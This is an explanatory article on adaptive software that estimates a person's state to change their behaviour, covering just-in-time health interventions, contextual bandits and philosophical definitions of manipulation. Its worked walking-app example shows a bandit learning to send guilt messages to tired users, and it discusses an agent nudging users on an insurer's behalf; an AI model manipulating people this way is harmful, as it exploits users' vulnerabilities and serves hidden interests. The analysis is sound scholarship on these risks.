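# Manipulation by AI systems that adapt to a person in order to change what they do

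## How a system tracks a person and chooses an intervention

An adaptive intervention system is software that estimates a person's state and repeatedly chooses an action meant to change what that person does. Examples include a fitness app that sends a reminder when its user has sat still for an hour, a language-learning app that picks each night's notification from a pool of wordings, and a chatbot that changes its tone when a user seems about to leave. Health researchers build such systems to help people stop smoking or brush their teeth, and companies build them to sell things and hold attention.

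The same techniques can be used to help a person or manipulate them. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works without giving a person reasons to weigh or forcing them, and it is wrong on most accounts. Salespeople and relatives have always manipulated people, but software of this kind can track one person for months, try different tactics on millions of others, and keep whatever works.

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) gave an early general account of software that learns to steer its users. It treated news recommenders, video games and fitness trackers as cases of one situation, in which a program's payoff depends on what a human does next. The program picks an action, the person's response reveals something about them and determines the payoff, and the cycle starts again. In the formal model,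 the program takes the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The interaction is cooperative where the person's goals coincide with the program's, and partly competitive to the degree that they diverge.

### From data to an estimate of the person

The system first collects data about the person. In *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) sort the data a health app can collect into three groups: measurements that a phone or watch takes automatically, such as steps, heart rate and time spent in the app; answers the user gives in questionnaires, diaries or chats; and context, such as the weather or the day of the week. In practice, sensors are the main source. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*,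 a review of systems for patients with chronic disease, found 11 studies that used wearables or other sensors and four that also used patients' own reports.

The software uses these data to infer a user state, meaning whatever its designers think matters about the person at that moment, such as mood, fatigue, habits or an intention to quit. The estimate may be very coarse. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) describes an exercise app that tracks location, weather and recent activity but cannot detect that its user has flu or a sprained ankle, so it keeps recommending walks. In the paper's method, users describe their condition in their own words, and a language model blocks any message that does not fit the description. In tests on simulated users, who reported being tired or having twisted an ankle,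 the learning method performed better with this filter than without it.

A chatbot can draw on the conversation itself. In *Know You Before You Speak*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe PUMA, a dialogue system for health counselling built around the observation that people in quite different states can say the same thing. A patient who mentions two weeks on a new medication may be worried about side effects, pleased with progress, or close to giving up. PUMA keeps a running set of probabilities over such hidden states. One part of its model predicts how a reply will shift the patient's state, and another predicts what a patient in each state is likely to say. PUMA then uses the patient's actual words to correct its estimate. It picks the reply that it predicts will reduce its uncertainty about the patient and lead towards preferred outcomes. Luo and colleagues report that PUMA outperformed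 language-model baselines over long dialogues on counselling benchmarks. The same equation would apply to other preferred outcomes, such as a customer continuing to pay for a subscription.

It is less clear how well general-purpose language models use such an estimate. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a small exploratory test of four model families, models gave better replies when they received a description of the user's state than when they received none. But correct descriptions did not reliably lead to better replies than equally structured descriptions of the wrong state, so the gain may have come from the extra structure or from the instruction to adapt.

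### Decision points, menus and rewards

A decision point is a moment at which the system selects an action. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, counted 11 studies with a decision point every minute, five with intervals of ten minutes to two hours between decision points, and 11 with decision points ranging from several times a day to once daily. Another 21 used short intervals but did not clearly specify them. The review mentions one study whose prompts included an explanation of why they had appeared.

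At each decision point, the system chooses from a set of actions, which usually includes doing nothing. Duolingo, the language-learning company, says in a blog post that it chooses from a pool of pre-written practice reminders, to which staff add new wordings after testing them on a small number of learners. Systems built on language models generate the wording instead. PUMA, for example, selects a type of reply and then writes it, so nobody reads the message before the user does.

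A learning system is trained to make a number, called the reward, as large as possible. In a blog post about its reminders, Duolingo describes the "payout" as a completed lesson. The post also remarks, lightly, that most people who have swiped a reminder away probably felt a bit guilty, but the payout it describes does not account for guilt. A data set that Duolingo released for researchers lists the template used for each of 200 million reminders and whether the user responded within two hours.

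After each response, the system revises its estimates of what works and updates its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action for each user state) to match. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, point out that the interface therefore both influences users and collects data. People do more of what a screen makes easy, and the system treats that behavior as evidence for showing more of the same. This process can continue without further involvement from the developers.

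### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

Health research has the most explicit version of this loop. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues set out its components in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (2018). A just-in-time adaptive intervention adjusts the kind, amount and timing of support to a person's changing condition and surroundings. Its designers look for moments of vulnerability, when a relapse or other harm is likely, and moments of opportunity, when a good change is likely. They also look for receptivity, which *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines as being able or willing to take in and use the support. For example, a system should not send a message about walking more to someone who is driving.

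*Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts with an app for people who want to stop smoking. The long-term goal is seven consecutive days without a cigarette by week 12. Because twelve weeks is too long to wait to learn whether a message worked, the app also has a short-term outcome, which is whether the person used a coping strategy in the past hour. Every two hours during the day, the app can suggest an easy strategy, suggest a more demanding one, or stay silent. A decision rule connects the person's state to these options: if the person reports high stress, the app sends a prompt, and otherwise it stays silent.

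To find out which rule to write, researchers run micro-randomised trials, in which the app picks an option at random at each decision point, so the same person receives different options many times. The trial of the smoking app ran for ten days, and its analysis covered 99 people and 4,752 decision points. The app did not randomise when the participant was driving or had switched on privacy mode. Zhang and colleagues warn that such data can be biased. People under stress may ignore a suggestion and also skip the survey that asks about it. The remaining records then over-represent the moments when the suggestion was well received, and the intervention looks better than it is. A commercial system that learns only from users who stay has a similar bias.

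In this literature, vulnerability is a reason to offer support. A betting company with the same estimate of when a gambler is close to relapse could use it to time a bonus offer, without changing the sensors, the decision points or the form of the rule.

### Contextual bandits

In the smoking example, a human wrote the rule. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, designers increasingly rely on artificial intelligence and control engineering to set such rules. Lei (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, made an early attempt to treat the task as a contextual bandit problem, an approach already used to place advertisements and news articles.

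The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces a row of machines with unknown odds has to spend some coins on finding out which ones pay and the rest on playing the best of them. In a contextual bandit the best machine depends on the situation. The policy that the algorithm tries to learn is

π(s) = argmaxₐ E[r | s, a]

In user state *s*, the system takes the action *a* from the menu with the highest expected immediate reward *r*. It does not know these expected rewards in advance, so it estimates them by trying actions on people. A common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for every action, draws one value at random from each range, and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with little history has a wide range, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets tried. As results come in, the ranges narrow, and the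 system chooses the most rewarding action nearly every time. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) notes that recently deployed health systems use contextual bandits of this type, with no explicit model of how the person changes.

The main simplification in bandit algorithms is that they optimize only the next reward. Full reinforcement learning also estimates how an action changes the person's later state, which makes it possible for a system to gain by changing its user over time. Karine and Marlin explain that health researchers accept the simpler method because a typical study has fewer than ten decision points a day and between tens and a few hundred participants. Bandits tend to do better with so little data, even though people clearly do change from one message to the next.

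Designers can address this gap by changing the reward. Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth-brushing, decides twice a day whether to send a message. In *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023) defined brushing quality as the seconds a user brushes minus the seconds of excessive pressure, capped at 180. They subtracted a penalty when the app messaged a user who already brushed well and had received messages at more than roughly half of recent decision points. A further penalty applied to any user above about 80 percent. The stated reason is that burdened users respond less to later messages, and Trella and colleagues still judge the algorithm by total brushing quality. Annoyance therefore counts to the extent that it reduces later brushing. Designers could instead penalize annoyance as bad in itself, and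 a bandit would optimize that reward just as readily.

### Friction, pressure and feedback

Many of the actions on such menus fall under three headings. They overlap, and each has respectable uses.

Friction is the effort, delay or extra steps involved in an action, which a design can add or remove. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that less friction is not always better, contrary to a common assumption. A waiting period before a large purchase gives a person time to reconsider, and the social network X has asked users to read an article before they share it. One-click buying removes that kind of pause, and people buy on impulse. Adding friction also does harm when it hinders users from doing something they have decided to do. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their conversations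 out of model training. At the time, they had to either give up their chat history or find a request form through a help page, and none of the participants found the form.

Pressure makes refusal unpleasant through guilt, urgency or social disapproval. People sometimes ask for it, as when someone signs a commitment contract, promising friends to run three times a week and to answer to them for every missed run. The signer has arranged in advance to feel bad about skipping, and Chen and Schmidt count this among the useful ways to get a person moving. By contrast, when a chatbot sends repeated notifications until its user opens the app to make them stop, the user has not arranged the pressure, and it serves to raise the operator's usage figures.

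Feedback is what the system tells a person about their behavior. Švihrová and colleagues sketch a walking app that congratulates users who have reached their daily goal, tells those above 80 percent that they are almost there, and suggests a walk to the rest. These messages are accurate and help people see where they stand. But a streak counter that drops from 200 to zero because its owner spent a day in hospital poorly reflects that person's habits, and fear of seeing the zero can keep people tapping long after they have stopped learning or exercising. Withholding information also changes what people do. Some video feeds hide the clock so that viewers lose track of how long they have been watching.

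Unlike a fixed design, an adaptive system can give these treatments to different people at different times. It gives one user a quick exit and another a slow one, depending on what it predicts from its estimate of each user's state.

### A worked example

The walking app in this example is invented, as are its numbers. Once a day it sends either a neutral reminder, "Time for your walk?", or a guilt-inducing one, "You're letting yourself down again." The app can detect whether its user is tired or rested, and the chance that the user walks depends on both that state and the message.

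| User state | Chance of a walk, neutral reminder | Chance of a walk, guilt-inducing reminder | Guilt-inducing reminder after a distress cost of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rested | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Suppose the developers set the reward at 1 for a walk and 0 for no walk. A contextual bandit will try both messages, compare the results, and settle on guilt in both states, because guilt raises the chance of a walk from 0.20 to 0.35 when the user is tired and from 0.50 to 0.52 otherwise. Over 100 days, half of them tired, the expected number of walks rises from 35 to 43.5, and 7.5 of the 8.5 extra walks fall on tired days. The app will also detect the effect much sooner on tired days, when the user has the least energy to resist the pressure. At 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, the usual standards of a clinical trial, telling 0.35 from 0.20 takes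 about 135 messages of each kind, while telling 0.52 from 0.50 takes nearly 10,000 of each.

If the developers count distress by subtracting 0.20 from the reward for every guilt-inducing message, those messages are worth 0.15 on tired days and 0.32 on rested days. The neutral reminder is worth more in both states, so the app sends nothing else. The user and the learning algorithm are the same in both versions, and neither version has an explicit rule for or against shaming tired people.

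A small penalty on guilt concentrates the pressure on days when the user is tired. At a penalty of 0.10, guilt is worth 0.25 when the user is tired, which still beats the neutral reminder's 0.20, but 0.42 when the user is rested, which loses to 0.50. The app therefore sends guilt only to tired users, as it would at any penalty between 0.02 and 0.15. It can do this only because it estimates fatigue. At a penalty of 0.10, an app that could not tell the two states apart would treat its user better. It would always send the neutral reminder, which is worth 0.35 averaged over tired and rested days, compared with 0.335 for guilt.

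The messages available to the app matter as much as its reward. If the developers delete the guilt-inducing message, the app cannot learn to send it, whatever the reward. If they add a third message that suggests a five-minute stroll, and tired users accept it with probability 0.36, then even an app rewarded only for walks will stop sending the guilt-inducing message on days when the user is tired.

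Real developers rarely have such a table. They can count walks, but they have to estimate distress from surveys, complaints or guesswork, and someone has to decide how many walks would justify a given amount of distress. Burr and colleagues see this as part of a general problem. A program trained on clicks learns what makes people click, but the clicks don't show whether it is offering something people want or exploiting a weakness.

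### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

Kinds of influence can be ranked roughly from most to least respectful. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence to weigh. For example, the walking app reports that its user is 2,000 steps short of a goal they chose and that rain will start at six. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option in place, as when the app adds a walk to the calendar by default and lets the user delete it. Manipulation comes next, and a plausible case is the guilt-inducing reminder timed for the hour when the user is most tired. Coercion uses force or threats to remove acceptable alternatives. An app that locked the phone until its owner had walked a mile would come close to coercion.

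Burr and colleagues draw these borders differently. They define coercion as restricting what the user can do, so an unskippable video before a news clip is a mild form of it. Under a definition that requires the loss of acceptable alternatives, the video is only a nuisance. Deception gets people to act on false premises, as clickbait does. Everything else is persuasion, which they divide into trading, where the software offers something that benefits both sides, and nudging, where it uses the user's biases and mental shortcuts, for good or ill. The scheme has no separate category for manipulation. The guilt-inducing reminder makes no claim that a fact-checker could refute and removes no option, so it would count as a nudge, like the calendar entry.

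Many people will feel that something is missing there, but it is hard to say what, and philosophers give competing answers. The user's own wishes complicate the matter, because they installed the app to walk more and the guilt-inducing reminder does get them out walking more often. If they had read both messages beforehand and chosen the harsh one for tired evenings, the arrangement would look much like a commitment contract. But in the example, the app found the message by trial and error, without the user choosing it.

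## What philosophers count as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but that large space also includes influence that hardly anyone would call manipulative, such as wearing a good suit to a job interview. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggerating the advantages of a choice, stirring up a fear, threatening to withdraw a friendship, and making a person doubt their own judgment. A definition of manipulation should cover most of these tactics and exclude cases like the suit.

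*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a case similar to the walking app's guilt-inducing reminder. A digital health assistant looks through its user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, uses it to show that nobody can classify such a message without a criterion for manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, which lead to different answers.

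### Bypassing reason

Many definitions start from the idea that a manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning. A subliminal message that made people buy cola without noticing the message would be a perfect example, although real subliminal advertising almost certainly can't do this. Taken literally, this idea excludes nearly everything people call manipulation. A guilt trip, for example, works on someone who hears it, understands it and thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten manipulative tactics and concludes that none of them would count as manipulation by this standard.

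A looser version counts any influence that works by something other than reasons. This includes guilt trips, but also gruesome photographs on cigarette packets and requests to imagine how another person feels. Klenk adds testimony as a counterexample, because people accept most of what a credible source tells them without working through it, yet the source has not manipulated them. Defenders can answer that feelings are often a sensible response to facts, so fear of lung disease counts as a response to reasons. They then have to explain which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the original question of what counts as manipulation.

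Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges the idea in another way, with examples of manipulators who use good arguments. In one, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months. To make it believable, he spends that time giving her sensible advice, making true claims that she can check, and criticizing liars. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she found his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, even though he had fully engaged her reason.

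The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful version from Massimo Renzo. In his view, manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. They deliberately interfere with the person's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This account handles guilt trips much better, but it is less clear how it applies to Gorin's acquaintance, who follows good advice because it is good.

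### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. The person must be unaware of the influence and unable to easily become aware of it. The definition suits online technology, and their cases include advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers and software that nudges workers. For example, someone who receives a notification from an adaptive system sees its wording, but not the estimate of their mood that triggered it or the other wordings that did worse in tests.

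Some manipulation is open, which is the obvious difficulty for accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and the victim of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is happening. Klenk gives the commercial example of a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and exhausting to cancel. A customer on the fourth cancellation screen usually knows what the company is doing.

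Susser and colleagues reply that open influence is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion, according to a note in Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). On this view, the nagging teenager is repeatedly making a poor case for a phone. That is consistent, but it means that some of the most familiar examples of manipulation no longer count. Others have argued that manipulators hide something else. Radim Bělohrad, for instance, argues that they always project intentions different from their real ones, but the nagging teenager's intention is obvious.

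Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if influence stops being manipulation once it comes into the open, the natural remedy is to train people to spot it, which puts the burden on the victims. For software, this view would have the odd result that a company could make its reminders non-manipulative without rewording them, by adding a notice that they use guilt and that an algorithm picks them for their effect.

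### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as trying to move another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion away from their ideal settings. At the ideal settings, a person's beliefs are true, and they attend to the relevant ones. Their desires match what they believe there is most reason to do. Their emotions fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

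Shakespeare's Iago does this when he gets Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of adultery, then exploits the jealousy that follows. Another example from the same paper is closer to what an adaptive system might do. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Her worry may be well founded, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

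Noggle's definition also explains how the same technique can be innocent in one case and manipulative in another. A speaker who describes a famine vividly so that listeners feel the sorrow she thinks it deserves is moving them towards the ideal. Noggle calls this a kind of counseling, even when it works by non-rational means.

Noggle holds that the ideals that count are the influencer's, by analogy with lying. A person who asserts what they believe to be false is lying, even if it turns out to be true. Similarly, a person manipulates someone by steering them towards a state that the influencer regards as faulty. An advantage of this view is that people can tell whether they are manipulating someone. It also implies that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, and adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation.

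Werner gives harder cases. In one, a racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group, intending to frighten her and cloud her thinking, because he believes that fear and submission are ideal for her. In another, Egon believes that the ideal state of every other person is whatever serves Egon. He lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but on this definition he can never manipulate anybody. Noggle could repeat his comparison with a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat and so is not lying, but it is easier to accept for that man than for Egon. A company whose staff sincerely believed that more time in their app was good for everyone could claim the same exemption.

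The definition also seems to miss manipulators who have no interest in tricking anyone. In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a bad cook tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. He wants her to eat, but he need not want her to believe anything false or feel anything he considers inappropriate.

### Pressure

Cases like Mark's have led other philosophers to think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in their 1986 work on medical consent. A physician makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced the drug is a good idea but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. By contrast, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe coercion as using incentives so strong that nobody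 could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

The view that manipulation is non-coercive pressure fits nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it doesn't fit Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most defenders of the view claim only that such pressure is one way to manipulate. Even this weaker claim may be too broad, because some non-coercive pressure may not be manipulative. A woman who truthfully tells her brother that she will be very sad if he misses her wedding makes it unpleasant for him to stay away, but she also gives him a good reason to come.

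Noggle has since tried to explain both pressure and trickery with one theory, first in a 2025 book and then in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026). On this theory, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure produces weakness of will, so that the person gives in against their better judgment. The theory holds only if pressure always works this way. The physician example suggests it may not, because a patient might sensibly judge that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking one unnecessary pill.

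### Indifference to reasons

Klenk himself defines manipulation by why the influencer chose a particular method. In his 2024 paper, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. Revealing reasons means helping people to act on reasons because they recognize them, and a picture or a show of emotion can do this as well as an argument.

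In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this attitude negligence and tests for it by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons to the person. A persuader would have, but someone who uses whatever works would have carried on. Klenk applies the test to a politician who does not care about the environment at all but gives excellent arguments for protecting it because voters care. She fails the test, as Mark does, so she manipulates her audience even though her arguments are sound, just as Gorin's would-be liar manipulated with sound advice.

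The account works best for automated design. Klenk mentions software that tests versions of a web page on visitors and automatically installs whichever one sells most. The winning version may well contain a dark pattern, though the site's owner never meant to trick anybody and may not have looked at it. The account also fits the bandit algorithm in the walking app, which would have stopped using guilt if something else had produced more walks. Klenk allows that the aim can be a function of the system rather than anyone's intention, and several other definitions also try to cover software that has no intentions.

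Klenk's definition may be too broad. The same bandit would send the neutral reminder if it scored better, and would still take no account of the user's reasons, so the reminder would count as manipulation too. Klenk acknowledges a risk that the definition will classify all generative AI as manipulative, which would not help anyone tell good systems from bad ones. He suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of manipulation. The neutral reminder might pass this test, but the politician's speech would pass too, even though she manipulates under Klenk's definition.

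*Interpersonal Manipulation* adds a condition that the method must actually reveal reasons. Read literally, this condition would make a sincere teacher a manipulator if her explanation confused the class. The 2024 wording avoids this problem because it concerns only the aim behind the choice.

### Mixed definitions, and none

Definitions that each catch some cases can be joined with "or". Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The AI researchers Kenton and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for language-model agents, with a definition that covers bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. A joint definition covers more cases, but it also keeps the false positives of each part, and Klenk points out that it gives designers no single thing to avoid. For example, a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence but do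 nothing about pressure. Patricia Greenspan has proposed a tighter combination, in which manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception. Peer pressure without lies and misdirection without pressure are both counterexamples.

Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Shlomo Cohen develops the idea in a 2025 book. In his view, seeing something as manipulation means seeing the manipulator as operating a person like a mechanism. This description has no sharp boundary, but it fits better the more features are present, such as getting into someone's head, exploiting their vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects the person does not want, and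 departing from what people expect in the situation.

This need not stop anyone from studying the subject. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison with geologists, who study mountains without an exact rule for when a hill becomes one. The drawback, they add, is that if manipulative acts share no feature, no single moral reason can count against all of them. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Anne Barnhill suggests that when people call an online influence manipulative, we work out what concern they are expressing and then ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. For a particular app, this is often the more productive approach, because a user who resents the shaming and a user who resents the snooping through receipts may both say "manipulative" but want different things fixed.

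### The shamed meal

Klenk does not rule on the health assistant himself. Applying the definitions to it gives the following results.

| Account | Is the message manipulative? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No on the strict reading; yes if an appeal to shame is enough | How broadly one reads "bypassing" |
| Hidden influence | Only if the assistant conceals something important | Whether the user knows that it reads purchases and picks wordings for their effect |
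| Trickery | Yes if the developers think shame is excessive; no if they sincerely think the user deserves it | The developers' beliefs |
| Pressure | Yes, mildly | How unpleasant the message makes the next such order |
| Mistake | Yes if the shame is unwarranted, or if the user gives in against their own judgment | The user's situation and state of mind |
| Indifference | Yes if the assistant sends it simply because it changes what people order | Why the assistant chose this message over others |
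| No definition | Probably, as a matter of degree | How many typical features are present, and how strongly |

Most of these answers depend on facts that are not in the message. Klenk makes the same point with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. Someone who reads only the transcripts can form a view about whether the system used pressure. To apply the indifference test, they would also need to know what the system's reward was and which alternatives it tried. To apply Noggle's original test, they would have to ask the developers what they believed.

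The wording does offer some evidence, since it includes no fact about the meal and no goal of the user's. An assistant trying to give the user a reason could have written that this was the third takeaway of the week and that the user had set a limit of two. That might also hurt, but the user could check it and argue with it, for example by pointing out that the meal was for a neighbor, which a purchase history does not show.

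### The same prompt, sent for an insurer

An AI agent can send the same message for a person's benefit or for someone else's. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that prompts a person to stand up. In one version, it does so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk. In the other, it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer that requires certain behavior from its customers. Jenkins and colleagues think the first may serve the person's interests and the second may be exploitative manipulation. They say current frameworks don't provide a reliable way to tell the two apart.

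A definition based on pressure or on bypassing reason hardly applies here, because the words and the effort of getting out of a chair are the same. The hidden-influence definition fits better, provided the user does not know about the insurer. Whether the prompt counts as trickery depends on the user's readings, because a prompt from a health assistant suggests that the user's body needs a break. If the readings are normal and the agent is filling a quota, the developers are inviting a false belief. If the readings are worrying and the insurer merely happens to want the same thing, the user has learned something true and useful.

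Klenk's account gives the most surprising result because it depends on how the means of influence are chosen, not on who profits. He holds that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine does not manipulate passers-by, even if the marketer cares nothing for them. An insurer's agent could likewise avoid manipulation by telling users that they have been sitting for three hours and that their discount depends on regular breaks. An agent that sends whatever gets people out of their chairs would be manipulating them, even if it acted for their own good.

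This looks perverse only if manipulation has to be the only complaint. Greenspan suggests that manipulation, where it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Someone who uses a health assistant expects it to work for them. If it secretly works for an insurer, they can object to its disloyalty even when every prompt is accurate and gently worded. Disclosing the arrangement would partly address that objection, but it would not help a user who objects to being shamed.

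### Nudges and the crowded train

The longest-running practical dispute about these definitions is over nudges, an idea that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced. For example, a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level because people will eat more of it. A surgeon who favors an operation tells the patient that 90 percent survive it, since fewer people might agree if told that 10 percent die. Nutrition labels are a milder case. They give information, but someone still chose which information to include, such as calories rather than taste.

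Defenders of nudging point out that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give one figure first, and something has to be at eye level in the cafeteria. If people will be influenced anyway, it seems harmless to influence them for the better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that although people are always subject to some accidental non-rational influence, this does not license others to use it on purpose. In its example, Jones and a rival for the same job are riding the subway to their interviews. The car is so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other, and Jones uses the opportunity to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Nobody would excuse him for doing this just because some bumping was inevitable.

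The story refutes the argument from inevitability, but it does not show that deliberate framing is always wrong. A passenger who has to lean on somebody may lean where it will hurt least. Jones's shove is objectionable because he aims it against the other man's interests, and framing can be objectionable for the same reason. Gorin describes a doctor who does not want to give a scarce treatment to a 90-year-old patient. The patient values any chance of a longer life and has been insisting on the treatment. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, and she turns it down. He has not lied, and doctors cannot avoid framing such facts somehow, but he chose this frame to defeat her values.

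The cafeteria manager has kinder aims, and philosophers disagree about whether he is a manipulator. Klenk says he is, because he arranges the food according to what works to change people's choices. Under Noggle's original test, the answer depends on whether the manager thinks he is drawing attention to something that deserves it. Philosophers also disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and several think a nudge can be manipulative and still justified.

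The argument from inevitability is even weaker for adaptive systems. A cafeteria has one layout, which everyone can see, while software can show each person a different one. A surgeon has to use some frame, but nobody has to search for the one that will work on a particular patient at a particular time.

### When manipulation is wrong

Whether an act is manipulation is a separate question from whether it is wrong, and Allen Wood argues that the definition should keep the two apart. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, calling an app wrong because it is manipulative would not explain why it is wrong. Wood also gives an example of manipulation that invites praise, in which a politician skillfully manipulates a heckler into silence when he could have called security.

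Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb seems justified. One explanation is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but other considerations can outweigh that wrong. Another is that manipulation is presumed wrong but in some cases isn't wrong at all, as seems true of a feint in football or a film that makes its audience cry. Marcia Baron combines the two. The difference matters in practice because, on the first view, developers whose guilt-inducing message prevents heart attacks should still look for an honest message that works as well. Cohen goes furthest in the other direction, counting much of the tact that smooths social life as manipulation and concluding that manipulation is not even typically bad.

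Philosophers disagree just as much about why manipulation is wrong. Harm is an obvious explanation, but it doesn't account for what is wrong with manipulation that benefits its target. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock object, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, and that whether online technology reduces autonomy is an empirical question. Sarah Buss likewise argues that a manipulator normally relies on the other person to make their own choice. One reply is that false information and pressure make people worse at achieving the goals they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy in a legitimate sense.

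Claudia Mills thinks the problem with manipulation is that the manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", using a bad reason as readily as a good one if it moves the person. Sophie Gibert denies that there is a wrong specific to manipulation. In her view, wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right, and critics should say which one.

These disagreements affect what can excuse manipulation by a health assistant. Its developers might defend it by saying that the user chose the goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He seems to have done right on balance, but it would have been better to find another way. Renzo's explanation is that Irving still imposes an end on Tonya, even though that end is reaching her own goal, and does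 not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

Gorin is more permissive in some cases. He imagines a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that the patient's own considered judgments support. He calls this manipulation but thinks it is not wrong at all, because depression has left the patient insufficiently responsive to reasons and the patient has good reason to make the decision. The user of a health assistant may well have good reason to make the decision it encourages, but someone ordering noodles after a long day is normally responsive enough to reasons.

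Klenk notes that some people may willingly adopt a health assistant because its manipulative tactics work, and he leaves open whether their consent makes the tactics acceptable. Whether these users are manipulated at all depends on the definition. If manipulation has to be hidden, a user who fully understands and accepts the method isn't being manipulated. If it is a form of pressure, the user has agreed to be manipulated, much as someone who signs a commitment contract agrees to be pressured.

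It also matters when a person consents. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, so an agreement that the assistant brought about by shaming the person would count for little. Klenk imagines an AI system that gradually persuades its users that covertly influencing people and leading them into mistakes are legitimate persuasion. Their approval would then be a result of the system's influence. Consent is much stronger from a person who chooses the harsh setting before the first message, knows what it involves and can easily turn it off than from one who says, after a year of it, that they don't mind.

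### Sunstein's right against manipulation

In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022), a longtime defender of nudges, gives two independent arguments for a moral right not to be manipulated. The Kantian argument is that manipulation, like lying, insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The welfare argument is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, and a manipulator replaces their choices with those of someone who lacks critical information.

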